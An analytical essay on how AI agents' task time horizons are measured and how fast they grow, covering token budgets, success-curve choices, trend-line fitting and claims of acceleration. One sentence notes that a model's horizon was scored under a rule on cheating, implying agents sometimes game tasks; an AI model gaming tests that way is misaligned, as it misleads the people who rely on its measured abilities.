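A fixed token budget can hold back new models more than old ones. If an agent uses 500,000 tokens for each hour a task takes a human, a budget of 8 million tokens will run out on any task longer than 16 hours. A model with a five-minute horizon never comes near the limit, since a five-minute task takes about 40,000 tokens. But a model that could otherwise complete 40-hour tasks would need 20 million tokens for each, so its measured horizon would be only around 16 hours.

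Raising the budget only postpones the problem. In this example, quadrupling the budget allows two more doublings of the horizon, which take about 260 days at a doubling time of 131 days. The budget would have to grow as fast as the horizon to avoid slowing the measured trend, unless newer models needed fewer tokens for the same work.

In its scaffold tests, METR gave Opus 4.5 a budget of 8 million tokens per run and GPT-5 a budget of 16 million. It then plotted what each agent would have scored with smaller budgets, counting any unfinished run as a failure. If the score is still rising at the full budget, the agent may need more tokens. The curve for Opus 4.5 with Claude Code had not clearly levelled off, so METR repeated the test with 32 million tokens. The preliminary horizon barely changed, which is fairly direct evidence that the original budget wasn't limiting the best model of late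 2025.

The same may not hold for the models that followed. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, distinguishes two ways models benefit from extra computation while they work on a task. Early reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, improved only up to about the largest amount they had used per task in training. A model trained with up to 100,000 tokens of reasoning per task would have done no better with a million. Some newer models keep improving well past their training limit. Tillman believes that developers began to master this only in the year before November 2026, and perhaps only in some fields. It is probably easiest in fields where a model can recognise partial progress, such as mathematics and cybersecurity. Cybersecurity is one of the main fields in METR's suite.

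If Tillman is right, a 2024 model doesn't benefit from a generous budget, while a 2026 model could benefit from an even larger one. Suppose the budget halves the newest model's measured horizon, doesn't affect the oldest model's, and has an effect that grows steadily over the two years between them. A true doubling time of 79 days would then appear as 89 days. Nobody has published a measurement of the effect on METR's suite, and the test with Opus 4.5 came too early to settle the question.

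Cost is one reason to cap the token budget. Running each of 228 tasks six times makes 1,368 runs, which could use up to 11 billion tokens with a cap of 8 million per run, or 44 billion with a cap of 32 million. At an illustrative price of one dollar per million tokens, the maximum bill per model rises from about $11,000 to $44,000. But a run that used all 8 million tokens would cost $8, while a person paid METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour would cost $1,500 for a 30-hour task. A tester who wanted to know what AI can do for the price of human work would allow far more tokens on long tasks than on short ones.

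### Removing written reasoning

The most drastic limit is to forbid chain of thought, the intermediate steps that models normally write out before they answer. A model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so writing out the steps gives it more computation and a place to keep partial results. A June 2026 study of time horizons without chain of thought found a doubling time of roughly a year, with a range of 246 to 387 days across task categories.

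Horizons without written reasoning therefore grow by a factor of about 2 a year, or between 1.9 and 2.8 depending on the category, against 6.9 for METR's ordinary horizons since 2023. In doublings, the comparison is:

with reasoning and tools: 365 / 131 ≈ 2.8 doublings a year

without written reasoning: about 1 doubling a year

difference: about 1.8 doublings a year

By this estimate, nearly two thirds of the growth since 2023 depends on what models do while working on a task. The share is 47% using the study's fastest category and 66% using its slowest. It is a little under half if the ordinary trend is METR's 196-day doubling time since 2019.

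The subtraction would be exact only if both trends came from the same tasks and models. METR's tasks also require a model to use tools, read error messages and correct its mistakes, so the difference of 1.8 doublings includes progress in these skills as well as in reasoning. The two parts are also not independent, because a model that makes fewer errors per step can sustain a longer chain of reasoning. Some progress in the underlying model therefore appears only when the model is allowed to write out its reasoning.

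Evidence on timing also suggests that reasoning is a large contributor. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research group Epoch AI, examined four measures of AI capability and found a clear acceleration in several of them around the release of the first reasoning models in 2024. Epoch AI warns that the speed-up may be smaller on tasks whose answers are hard to check, because developers train reasoning models largely on problems with checkable answers. Such training should help most on tasks like METR's, which a program can score.

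## Choosing the curve and the success threshold

METR's headline horizons use a 50% success rate. That is a low standard for most work, so METR also publishes horizons at 80%, which are about five times shorter. Whether the two horizons grow at the same rate depends on whether the fitted curves for old and new models have the same slope.

### From 50% to 80%

The logistic formula links the two horizons. At 80% success the odds are 4 to 1, so the log-odds are ln 4, or about 1.39, where ln is the natural logarithm. Writing h50 and h80 for the two horizons gives:

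β (log₂ h50 − log₂ h80) = ln 4

h80 = h50 × 2^(−ln 4 / β)

The 80% horizon is the 50% horizon divided by 4.96 when the slope β is 0.6, and by 3.3 when the slope is steeper, at 0.8. METR's original figures for GPT-5 were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 5.5, which corresponds to a slope of 0.57.

Taking logarithms shows what happens to growth:

log₂ h80 = log₂ h50 − ln 4 / β

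If every model has the same slope, the last term is the same for all of them, and the two horizons have the same doubling time. If newer models have steeper slopes, the gap between the horizons narrows and the 80% horizon grows faster. Suppose the 50% horizon doubles every four months, and the slope rises from 0.6 to 0.8 over two years:

gap at the start: ln 4 / 0.6 = 2.31 doublings

gap at the end: ln 4 / 0.8 = 1.73 doublings

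growth at 50%: 24 / 4 = 6 doublings

growth at 80%: 6 + 0.58 = 6.58 doublings, or one every 3.65 months

If the slope fell from 0.8 to 0.6 instead, the 80% horizon would double every 4.4 months. So even a large change in slope alters the 80% doubling time by only about a tenth.

Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon was roughly a fifth as long as the 50% horizon but followed a similar trend, and METR still describes the two trends as very similar. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR reads both horizons off the same fitted curve.

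METR's research note of March 2026 gives better evidence that the slope is stable. METR left out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitted the curves to the rest, and predicted the results on the missing family. The predictions were best when every model's curve had the same slope, so most of the apparent differences in slope between models are probably noise. Noise may well also explain different doubling times at 50% and 80% when they are estimated from a handful of models.

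### Average tasks and random tasks

"80% success on one-hour tasks" can mean an 80% chance of success on a one-hour task of average difficulty, or an average success rate of 80% across all one-hour tasks. These differ because tasks that take people an hour vary greatly in how hard they are for AI. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimated both with item response theory, a method from exam testing that infers the candidates' ability and the questions' difficulty together. In Moss's model, a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long.

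At 50% success, the two definitions give the same horizon. At 80%, they differ by roughly a factor of ten or more, because an unusually hard task can lower an 80% success rate much more than an unusually easy one can raise it. Moss estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty and 0.8 minutes across all tasks. METR's figure was 15 minutes.

Kwa replied to Moss that METR's figure is closer to a horizon across all tasks than to one for average tasks, since the curve is fitted to every run at a given length. Moss had described it as a horizon for average tasks and withdrew the description. Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR and wrote its research note, had built a similar statistical model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent AI models. Barry suspected that Moss's shortest figures came from treating guessed human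 times like measured ones, which makes task difficulty look more varied than it is.

Competent analysts can disagree about an 80% horizon by a factor of ten or more, but their estimates of its growth rate hardly differ. In Moss's model, the two kinds of 80% horizon rise in parallel, with one far below the other.

### Failures on easy tasks

A model's results on very short tasks can change its estimated horizon on long ones. Strong models occasionally fail tasks that ought to be trivial. A steep logistic curve predicts almost no such failures, and the fitting procedure heavily penalises confident predictions that turn out wrong. If a model passes 90% of a group of tasks where the curve predicts 99.9%, the whole fitted curve can become noticeably flatter. For a strong model, a flatter curve gives a shorter 80% horizon and a longer 50% horizon.

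METR demonstrated this by altering the results of Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. The altered results were strictly better, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

The same note tested eleven other ways of relating success to task length, including a shared slope, a 99.5% cap on the chance of success, curves that allow more failures on easy tasks, and running averages that assume no formula. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The estimates for older models generally changed less.

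Random errors in the human times also flatten the curve, because they mix easy tasks in with hard ones. They matter most at the long end of the suite, where the recorded times are likely to be too high. Barry estimated the effect by adding more noise to the times, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to no noise. The correction cut the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, and hardly affected models before Opus 4.5. Barry could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

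These two corrections overlap, so applying both in full would be wrong. Using a shared slope already shortens the horizon, and removing the noise then shortened it by only another 6%, to 7 hours 51 minutes.

A horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes for Opus 4.6 would lengthen the two-point doubling time since GPT-4 from 138 days to about 151, if GPT-4's own horizon stayed the same. At 80% the alternative curves push the other way, since they lengthen the horizons of recent models. **A careful refit could therefore show slower growth at 50% and faster growth at 80%, from the same runs.**

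### The correction of March 2026

METR's own curves were slightly too shallow until 3 March 2026 because of regularisation, a standard way to avoid fitting noise by discouraging extreme parameter values. METR's version subtracted a penalty proportional to β².

By flattening the fitted curve, the penalty moved the 50% horizon away from the lengths of most tasks in the suite. Most tasks are shorter than a strong model's horizon and longer than a weak model's, so the penalty lengthened recent horizons and shortened early ones, which made growth look too fast.

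METR fixed this by making the penalty negligible, which lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 12. The doubling times that METR published in January 2026 predate the fix. The fix lowered recent models' horizons by at most 20%. If it lowered the newest horizon by that much and left the oldest unchanged, the doubling time since 2023 would rise from 131 days to about 137.

METR's penalty had made 80% horizons too short for models in general. For GPT-5, the original 50% and 80% horizons imply a slope of 0.57. *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, which fits the same task set without the penalty, reports a slope for GPT-5 equal to 0.77 in base-2 units. If the 50% horizon stayed at 2 hours 17 minutes, that slope would put the 80% horizon at about 39 minutes, compared with METR's original 25. Some of the difference may come from other choices in the fit. Fixing the penalty raised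 the 80% horizons of early models more than those of recent ones, so it also slowed the measured growth at 80%.

### The half-life debate

The choice of curve matters far more at 99% success, a level that much useful work requires. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, proposed a very simple curve. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an AI agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task. Ord's rationale was that a task consists of many steps, any of which could end the attempt. Success then falls like the number of atoms in a radioactive sample:

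p = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the time a human takes to complete the task and h is the 50% horizon, which in this model is a half-life. An agent with a one-hour half-life completes half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull curve, which engineers use to study how machine parts fail:

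p = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

When k is 1, this is Ord's curve. The risk of failure per minute falls as a task goes on if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model. It was between about 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord accepted the result and gave up the constant-rate hypothesis.

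The table compares the three curves for a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on 64-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, slope 0.6 | 3 h 14 min | 5 min | 23% |
| Constant failure rate | 5 h 9 min | 14 min | 6% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 2 h 25 min | 50 s | 20% |

The logistic and Weibull curves give 80% horizons that differ by a factor of about two and 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 17. We can't tell from the data which curve is right. In one comparison of 14 AI models, Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted seven better and the logistic curve fitted the other seven better. The curves nearly coincide at moderate success rates, and telling them apart at very low failure rates could take more than 10,000 tasks. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve as more plausible before considering the data, but regards 99% horizons as deeply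 uncertain.

METR does not publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could spoil the result. If one task in a hundred were impossible because of a bug, even a perfect model could not score above 99%.

The doubling time of the 99% horizon is easier to estimate than its level. Each of the three curves depends only on the ratio of t to h, so if a curve's shape stays the same from model to model, the 99% horizon doubles as fast as the 50% horizon. Hamilton found no correlation between the shape parameter k and model size, and Ord observes that k changed little as models improved. On this evidence, 99% horizons have been growing at about the same rate as 50% horizons.

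That conclusion is more fragile at 99% than at 80%. In the earlier example, where the slope rises from 0.6 to 0.8 over two years, the 99% horizon gains 1.9 more doublings than the 50% horizon. Its doubling time would be 3.0 months, compared with 3.65 at 80% and four at 50%. A drift in slope too small to see in the published trends could still matter a lot for forecasts that depend on very reliable AI.

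### Falling risk or different tasks

Hamilton and Ord interpret a k below 1 to mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail once it gets through the early part of a task. But the same curve can appear when the risk of failure stays constant within each task, as long as some tasks are harder than others.

Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of ten hours. The agent's success rate averages 72% on one-hour tasks, 56% on two-hour tasks, 41% on four-hour tasks and 29% on eight-hour tasks. Reading these figures as a single survival curve would suggest that 28% of attempts fail in the first hour, but only about 8% of the remaining attempts fail in each hour between the fourth and the eighth. Yet the hourly failure rate is constant within each task. It seems to fall because the agent fails nearly all the hard tasks at longer lengths,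 so most of the surviving attempts are on easy ones.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* proves that a logistic horizon curve, however precisely measured, cannot rule out a risk that rises within each task. In one simulation, differences between tasks produced a fitted k of 0.53 even though the risk within each task was constant.

METR's logistic model treats tasks of equal length as equally hard for a given AI model. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if this were true and runs were independent, all of an AI model's runs on a task would have the same outcome about 60% of the time. The actual figure is 83%, so tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty.

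*Within-task hazards of AI agents* used this agreement between runs to separate the two explanations, and found no evidence that risk falls within tasks. For the five strongest models on TH1, the estimates suggested that risk rises. This result was less consistent on TH1.1, and disappeared there when the analysis included only tasks that people had been timed on.

Even with repeated runs, the method assumes that the first hour of an eight-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. The paper tested an assumption of this kind on Qwen3-8B, an open model, using chains of 24 or 48 arithmetic steps with the same first 24 steps. In the first experiment, the model got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version and 573 of 800 runs of the long one. A follow-up traced most of the effect to the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. The same steps can therefore be harder when they are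 part of a longer task.

This dispute matters to someone deciding how to supervise a long run, because they need to know when failures happen. It does not affect the doubling time, since both explanations produce the same curve.

### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

The logistic, constant-rate and Weibull curves all treat task length the same way everywhere on the scale. Nguyen and Fithian relaxed this in their October 2026 reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the straight-line relation between log human time and difficulty with a spline, a smooth curve built from joined pieces:

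log-odds of success = α − β f(log₂ t)

Here α is the ability of a particular AI model, and f converts human time into difficulty for AI. The function f is a spline shared by all 26 models, and it can curve but never decrease. METR had previously fitted a separate spline to each model, which gave each curve too little data. The shared spline uses every model's results to estimate where the curve bends.

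A second version of their model lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty and accounts for the agreement between repeated runs. To test both versions, Nguyen and Fithian split the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results for each group from the other four. Both versions beat the shared-slope logistic on all twelve of their accuracy measures. The gains came largely from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era. Some of the new horizon estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals.

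The spline is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat, so a small gain in ability can raise a model's 50% horizon from 2 minutes to 30.

An invented example shows how much this could distort a growth rate. Suppose that with steady progress the horizon doubles every four months on most of the scale, but that going from 2 to 30 minutes, which is 3.9 doublings, is only as big a step in difficulty as one doubling elsewhere. The horizon would cross that stretch in four months, doubling about once a month. Over two years that included the crossing, it would double 5 + 3.9 = 8.9 times, or once every 2.7 months. Over two years that didn't include it, the horizon would double every four months, although ability grew at the same pace in both periods.

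METR's published trend covers this range, with 3.1 of the 6.5 doublings between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 on TH1.1 falling below 30 minutes. But METR's logistic curve can't follow the flat stretch, so it estimates each horizon from the model's results on all the tasks, which protects the trend from most of the distortion. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the ability scores from their second model, the results matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). For models in this range, METR's figure works better as an ability score labelled in minutes than as the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

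Growth also stayed fast after models left the flat stretch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes on TH1.1, and Opus 4.5, released 273 days later, had one of 320 minutes. That is a doubling every 113 days, slightly faster than METR's figure of 131 days for the period since 2023. Two models over nine months are weak evidence, but they give no sign that the flat stretch produced the rapid growth.

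### Whether every doubling is an equal step

The flat stretch is an example of a broader objection. Lewis, in *General capability - and capabilities generally - have no good y-axis* (2026), argues that no measure of AI has units that stand for equal amounts of capability. A degree Celsius is the same difference in temperature anywhere on the scale, but nobody has shown that an extra hour or doubling of time horizon is the same improvement everywhere.

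After METR's correction, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 4.9 hours and Opus 4.6 about 12. Lewis points out that if capability were proportional to the horizon, that one version update would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to and including Opus 4.5. Measuring progress by doublings of the horizon avoids this result, but makes progress look steady instead of explosive. Lewis also suggests that the exponential trend may come from measuring tasks by the time a person needs, which seems to rise exponentially with difficulty. Steady gains in AI ability would then appear as exponential growth in the horizon.

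The best reply is that a time horizon can be useful without measuring capability. Vaintrob, in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (2026), makes a similar complaint about most benchmarks, whose scores depend on which questions the designers happened to include, but is less concerned about time horizons because they estimate a real-world quantity in natural units. Employers pay for work by the hour, and Lewis grants that completing tasks twice as long could reasonably count as being twice as productive. A commenter on Vaintrob's post went further and defended extrapolating a trend that has stayed straight, even if someone chose the scale to make it straight.

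The reply holds for the doubling time itself, which is a claim about hours and is true or false on any scale of ability. It holds less well for a claim that progress has sped up, because a shorter doubling time might mean either that models are improving faster or that they have reached a range where extra hours add little difficulty. Lewis thinks something similar may explain the apparent acceleration of 2024. If METR's shortest tasks separate strong models from weak ones less sharply than its longer tasks do, steady progress would look slow at first and then seem to speed up as models moved on to the longer tasks. Lewis finds this explanation consistent with the data but far from proved.

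The same question arises for the longer tasks that METR added in November 2026. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising in a straight line beyond the old limit of about 30 hours. If one-day and one-week tasks are almost equally hard for AI, horizons will grow quickly through that range with little new ability. If difficulty rises steeply there, horizons will stall even while models keep improving. Before interpreting a change in the doubling time as a change in the pace of progress, METR could plot how hard the new tasks are for AI against how long they take humans.

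## Choosing the models and dates for the trend line

The start date of a trend line changes the doubling time more than the choice between METR's two task sets does. The table shows METR's doubling times for frontier models, in days, with 95% intervals where METR gives them.

| Models released since | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 (162 to 223) | 196 |
| 2023 | 165 (129 to 211) | 131 (107 to 161) |
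| 2024 | 109 | 89 |

Switching from TH1 to TH1.1 shortens the doubling time by at most a fifth. It makes no difference to the trend since 2019, partly because both lines share their three oldest points. Starting the trend line in 2024 instead of 2019 shortens the doubling time by 44% on TH1 and 55% on TH1.1. On TH1.1, this raises the yearly growth factor from 3.6 to 17.

Anyone who needs a single growth rate has to pick one of these dates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the 131-day doubling time because the period since 2023 better matches the time in which developers have applied frontier AI to research. That is a growth rate of 1.93 natural-log units per year, with a range of 1.57 to 2.36. The 196-day doubling time would give 1.29, below that range. The range therefore leaves out the uncertainty about the start date, which is larger than the uncertainty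 it includes.

### Fitting the line

The trend line through the frontier models is the one with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. If d is a model's release date, y is the base-2 logarithm of its horizon, and d̄ and ȳ are the averages, the slope is:

b = Σ(d − d̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(d − d̄)²

Seven frontier models are enough to reproduce METR's TH1.1 result since 2023: GPT-4 0314 (a time horizon of 3.5 minutes), GPT-4 1106 (3.6), GPT-4o (5), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60), o3 (121), GPT-5 (214) and Claude Opus 4.5 (320). The slope of their trend line, b, is 0.00765 doublings a day, so the doubling time, 1/b, is 131 days.

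The standard error of the slope measures how much it would typically vary if the points scattered differently around the same line:

SE(b) = s / √Σ(d − d̄)²

Here s is the typical distance of a point from the line, calculated by dividing the sum of squared distances by n − 2, where n is the number of models, and taking the square root. For these seven models, s is 0.96 doublings, and the slope is 2.79 doublings a year with a standard error of 0.40. With so few points, a 95% interval extends 2.57 standard errors each way, from 1.77 to 3.81 doublings a year. This is equivalent to a doubling time between 96 and 206 days, so these seven models alone can't rule out the 196-day trend.

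Covering a longer period reduces uncertainty in the doubling time more than adding models does. Suppose the true doubling time is four months and models scatter around the trend line by half a doubling. Six evenly spaced releases over one year would typically give an interval from 2.6 to 9 months, which is too wide to distinguish a four-month doubling time from a seven-month one. Ten releases over one year would narrow it to between 2.9 and 6.5 months. Spreading the ten over two years would narrow it to between 3.4 and 4.9 months, which excludes seven months but still includes both 3.5 and 4.5.

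### What METR's intervals leave out

METR computes its interval of 107 to 161 days by resampling tasks and runs while keeping the same models and dates, so the interval doesn't show how much the rate depends on which models happened to come out or where the line starts. The wider interval of 96 to 206 days comes from the scatter of the models, though METR's fit includes more models, which should narrow that interval somewhat.

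Other researchers use the regression error instead. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) fitted a trend to 32 models released between February 2019 and November 2025 and found that the 80% horizon doubled every 6.8 months, with an interval of 6.0 to 7.8 months. METR found that the 50% horizon has doubled every 6.4 months since 2019, based on 17 frontier models. Including models behind the frontier doesn't seem to change the long-run rate much, although the two estimates also use different success thresholds. The interval from the 32 models is probably too narrow, because the regression treats them as independent when many are successive versions from the same few companies.

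### A slow year followed by a jump

Growth between pairs of frontier models shows why the start date matters so much. The first row uses TH1 horizons and the next three use TH1.1. The last row compares Opus 4.5 on TH1.1 with GPT-6 Astra on the longer-task suite that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November 2026. This comparison assumes a 40-hour working week.

| From | To | Days between | Doublings | Days per doubling |
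|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-4 0314 | 1,489 | 7.3 | 203 |
| GPT-4 0314 | GPT-4o | 426 | 0.5 | 830 |
| GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 287 | 3.6 | 80 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4.5 | 273 | 2.4 | 113 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-6 Astra | at most 361 | 2.9 | at most 124 |

Horizons barely grew in the fourteen months after GPT-4, then grew twelvefold in less than ten months. METR's own trend line includes models released between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, such as o1-preview, so the rise was less abrupt than it looks in the table. Part of the rise may also come from measuring horizons by task length, since Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly increases between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks.

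A trend line that starts in 2024 begins near the bottom of this jump. The five models above from 2024 and 2025 give a doubling time of 90 days, almost the same as METR's 89. Without GPT-4o, the other four give 120 days, so GPT-4o alone accounts for most of the difference between the rate since 2024 and the rate since 2023.

### Explanations for the faster rate

Chance could explain the difference between 89 and 131 days. The 95% interval for the five models since 2024 runs from 68 to 134 days, which just includes 131 but excludes 196. However, this test favors finding a speed-up, because people chose 2024 as the starting point after seeing where the curve bent. Models released since then provide a fairer test. Starting from Opus 4.5's horizon of 5.3 hours, a 196-day doubling time predicts 19 hours by METR's update of 20 November 2026, a 131-day doubling time predicts 36 hours, and an 89-day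 doubling time predicts 89 hours. Faisal reports a horizon of about a working week for GPT-6 Astra, which is closest to the 131-day prediction, though that figure depends on the estimated human times for the longest tasks.

Epoch AI found better evidence for a lasting change. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data for METR's horizons and three other measures, then checked how well each curve predicted the following six months. It then added one more observation and repeated the test. For METR's horizons, a mathematics index and Epoch's general capabilities index, two separate straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several curves that bend steadily upwards predicted almost as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate. The fourth measure showed no acceleration,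 but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. It came from a machine-learning benchmark that gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools.

If the change is lasting, the rate should be steady from 2025 onwards. The two most recent rows of the table, at 113 and at most 124 days, fit that well. Growth over shorter gaps is too erratic to test this. Opus 4.6 had more than twice the horizon of Opus 4.5, only about 74 days later, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR tested in June, had a slightly shorter horizon than Opus 4.6 under METR's standard rule on cheating.

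The speed-up could also be temporary. Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. When reinforcement learning uses 1% of the training computation, a developer can increase it tenfold and add only 9% to the total. Once it uses half, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, attributes some of the recent speed-up to reinforcement learning making progress easier, rather than to more research effort.

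After METR's January 2026 revision, some forecasters combined this account with the claim that horizons were growing tenfold a year, based on a doubling time of about 3.5 months for recent models. Two years at that rate give 6.9 doublings, compared with 3.4 at the old seven-month rate, so AI would have made four years of ordinary progress in two. The forecasters expected growth to return to the seven-month rate in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning became too expensive to keep scaling so quickly. That had not happened by November 2026, when the reported doubling time was 3.6 months, which is also tenfold growth a year. But the forecast period runs through 2027, and the growth rate has fallen from its 2024 peak, so the explanation is still possible.

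### Faster than exponential

Growth is faster than exponential if each doubling takes less time than the one before. If each takes 10% less, all the doublings together take ten times as long as the first, so the horizon becomes infinite by a finite date. But if the second doubling takes half as long as the first, the third a third as long, and so on, growth keeps accelerating but the horizon is finite on every date, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no upper limit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) warns against treating these two cases as the same. It also considers time horizons a poor measure for studying such growth, since they can become infinite when other measures of intelligence do not. A model that passed 60% of tasks at every length would have an infinite 50% horizon despite failing 40% of them.

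For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date. METR also rejected a curve that levels off, because growth had shown no sign of slowing and small changes in the data would have greatly changed the predicted ceiling.

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, assumed accelerating growth. That August, tdo (2025) posted GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes in *tdko's Shortform*. A commenter pointed out that the scenario's curve reached four hours by the end of the year, and doubted that any model would get there in time. The commenter was right, since even Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an 80% horizon of only a little over an hour.

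The case for acceleration became stronger in November 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used AECI, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's capabilities index, and found that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the interval for this estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI doing AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the speed-up could compound, since better models speed up the researchers who build the next ones.

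Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. dprkay (2026) replotted the published index scores in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that they also fit a jump with Anthropic's Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. Under that fit, growth still sped up, but the data would not show continuous acceleration.

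Time horizons don't show the pace doubling either. If the 131-day doubling time had halved in late 2025, horizons would have grown from Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours to about 245 hours by 20 November 2026, six times GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours. Errors in the human times are unlikely to be that large. The two measures may differ because a point on the index need not equal a fixed number of doublings, or because METR's assessment covered unreleased models at one company. So far, the public horizon data support a faster rate since 2024 much better than a rate that keeps rising.

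### Missing and unreleased models

METR doesn't present its chart as a complete record of the most capable models. It has limited staff and prioritizes tests that inform its risk assessments. Its page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a horizon.

A skipped model matters most at the end of a short trend. Suppose a model with a 16-hour time horizon came out 130 days after Opus 4.5, but METR skipped it, and the next model that METR measured at 16 hours came out 90 days later. The two-point doubling time since Opus 4.5 would rise from 82 days to 139. The doubling time since GPT-4 0314 would rise only from 138 days to 149.

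Some analysts predict missing horizons from Epoch's index. Naam (2026) criticizes this practice in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. The predictions depend on the past relationship between index and horizon still holding, so they can't independently confirm that the horizon trend has continued.

Unreleased models affect the slope only if the delay before release changes. If that delay shrank from six months to three over two years, public models would show 27 months of progress in those 24 months, and a true doubling time of 131 days would look like 116 days. The difference may be small for Anthropic. When dprkay compared two unreleased models with public ones of the same date, the gaps were equal to about three weeks of progress.

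More frequent releases can also make growth look faster, because the frontier at any date is the highest score so far. The best score among eight equally able models will usually be higher than the best among two, purely by luck. If the errors specific to each model are about 0.3 doublings, going from two such models to eight adds about a quarter of a doubling to the frontier. Over two years, that would reduce a measured doubling time of 131 days to 125. Epoch AI tested for this effect by filling in daily values between releases, and its main conclusions held.

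### Readings near the ceiling

Measurement errors near the top of a suite's range can bias the trend in either direction. A model's measured horizon can be far too long, but leaving out every reading above 16 hours removes models that scored high while keeping those that scored low by bad luck. Recording such readings as exactly 16 hours also flattens the trend line. For example, if the true horizon six months after Opus 4.5 was 32 hours, a cap at 16 would lengthen the estimated doubling time from about 70 days to about 115.

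### Reporting a growth rate

Two published rates are easier to compare if each researcher takes these steps:

1. List every model used, with its release date, horizon, task suite, success threshold and agent set-up. Name the notable models that are missing, and mark readings above the suite's reliable range.
2. Report the slope in doublings per year as well as the doubling time, and give both the interval from resampling tasks and the standard error from the scatter of models.
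3. Repeat the fit from several start dates, and again without the first model and without the last. If the rate changes a lot, report the range.
4. Before comparing two rates, refit both over the same dates. Subtract the slopes, not the doubling times, and divide the difference by √(SE₁² + SE₂²). This formula assumes that the errors are independent, so two trends that share models need a paired calculation.

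Doubling times of 131 and 196 days correspond to 2.79 and 1.86 doublings a year. If the two rates were estimated from separate data, each with a standard error of 0.40, their difference of 0.93 would be 1.6 times its own standard error, too little to establish that the rates differ.

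## Comparing growth rates between domains

In July 2025, METR published the first systematic comparison of growth rates across domains, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* It uses existing scores from nine benchmarks, on subjects ranging from mathematics contests to self-driving cars. Time horizons grew exponentially or slightly faster in the domains where they were a meaningful measure, but the rates varied widely.

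| Domain | 50% horizon in early 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, contest mathematics and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Computer use through a screen or web browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Tesla self-driving | measured differently | about 20 months |
| Questions about videos | no meaningful horizon | none |

METR's software tasks fell in the middle of the top row, so the rapid growth measured on them was not specific to METR's task suite. The rates vary widely. A horizon that doubles every two months grows 64-fold in a year, while one that doubles every six months grows 4-fold and one that doubles every 20 months grows 1.5-fold.

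The time horizon for computer use was 40 to 100 times shorter than the one for software, but it grew at the same rate. That gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, computer use was about two years behind. METR expects horizons on all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude, but that range alone doesn't show whether their doubling times differ.

### From an overall score to a horizon

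Most benchmark leaderboards give one overall percentage per model, and a single number can't determine both the horizon and the slope of the fitted curve. In these cases METR assumes a slope β of 0.6, the average on its software tasks. It also adds a term for lucky guesses:

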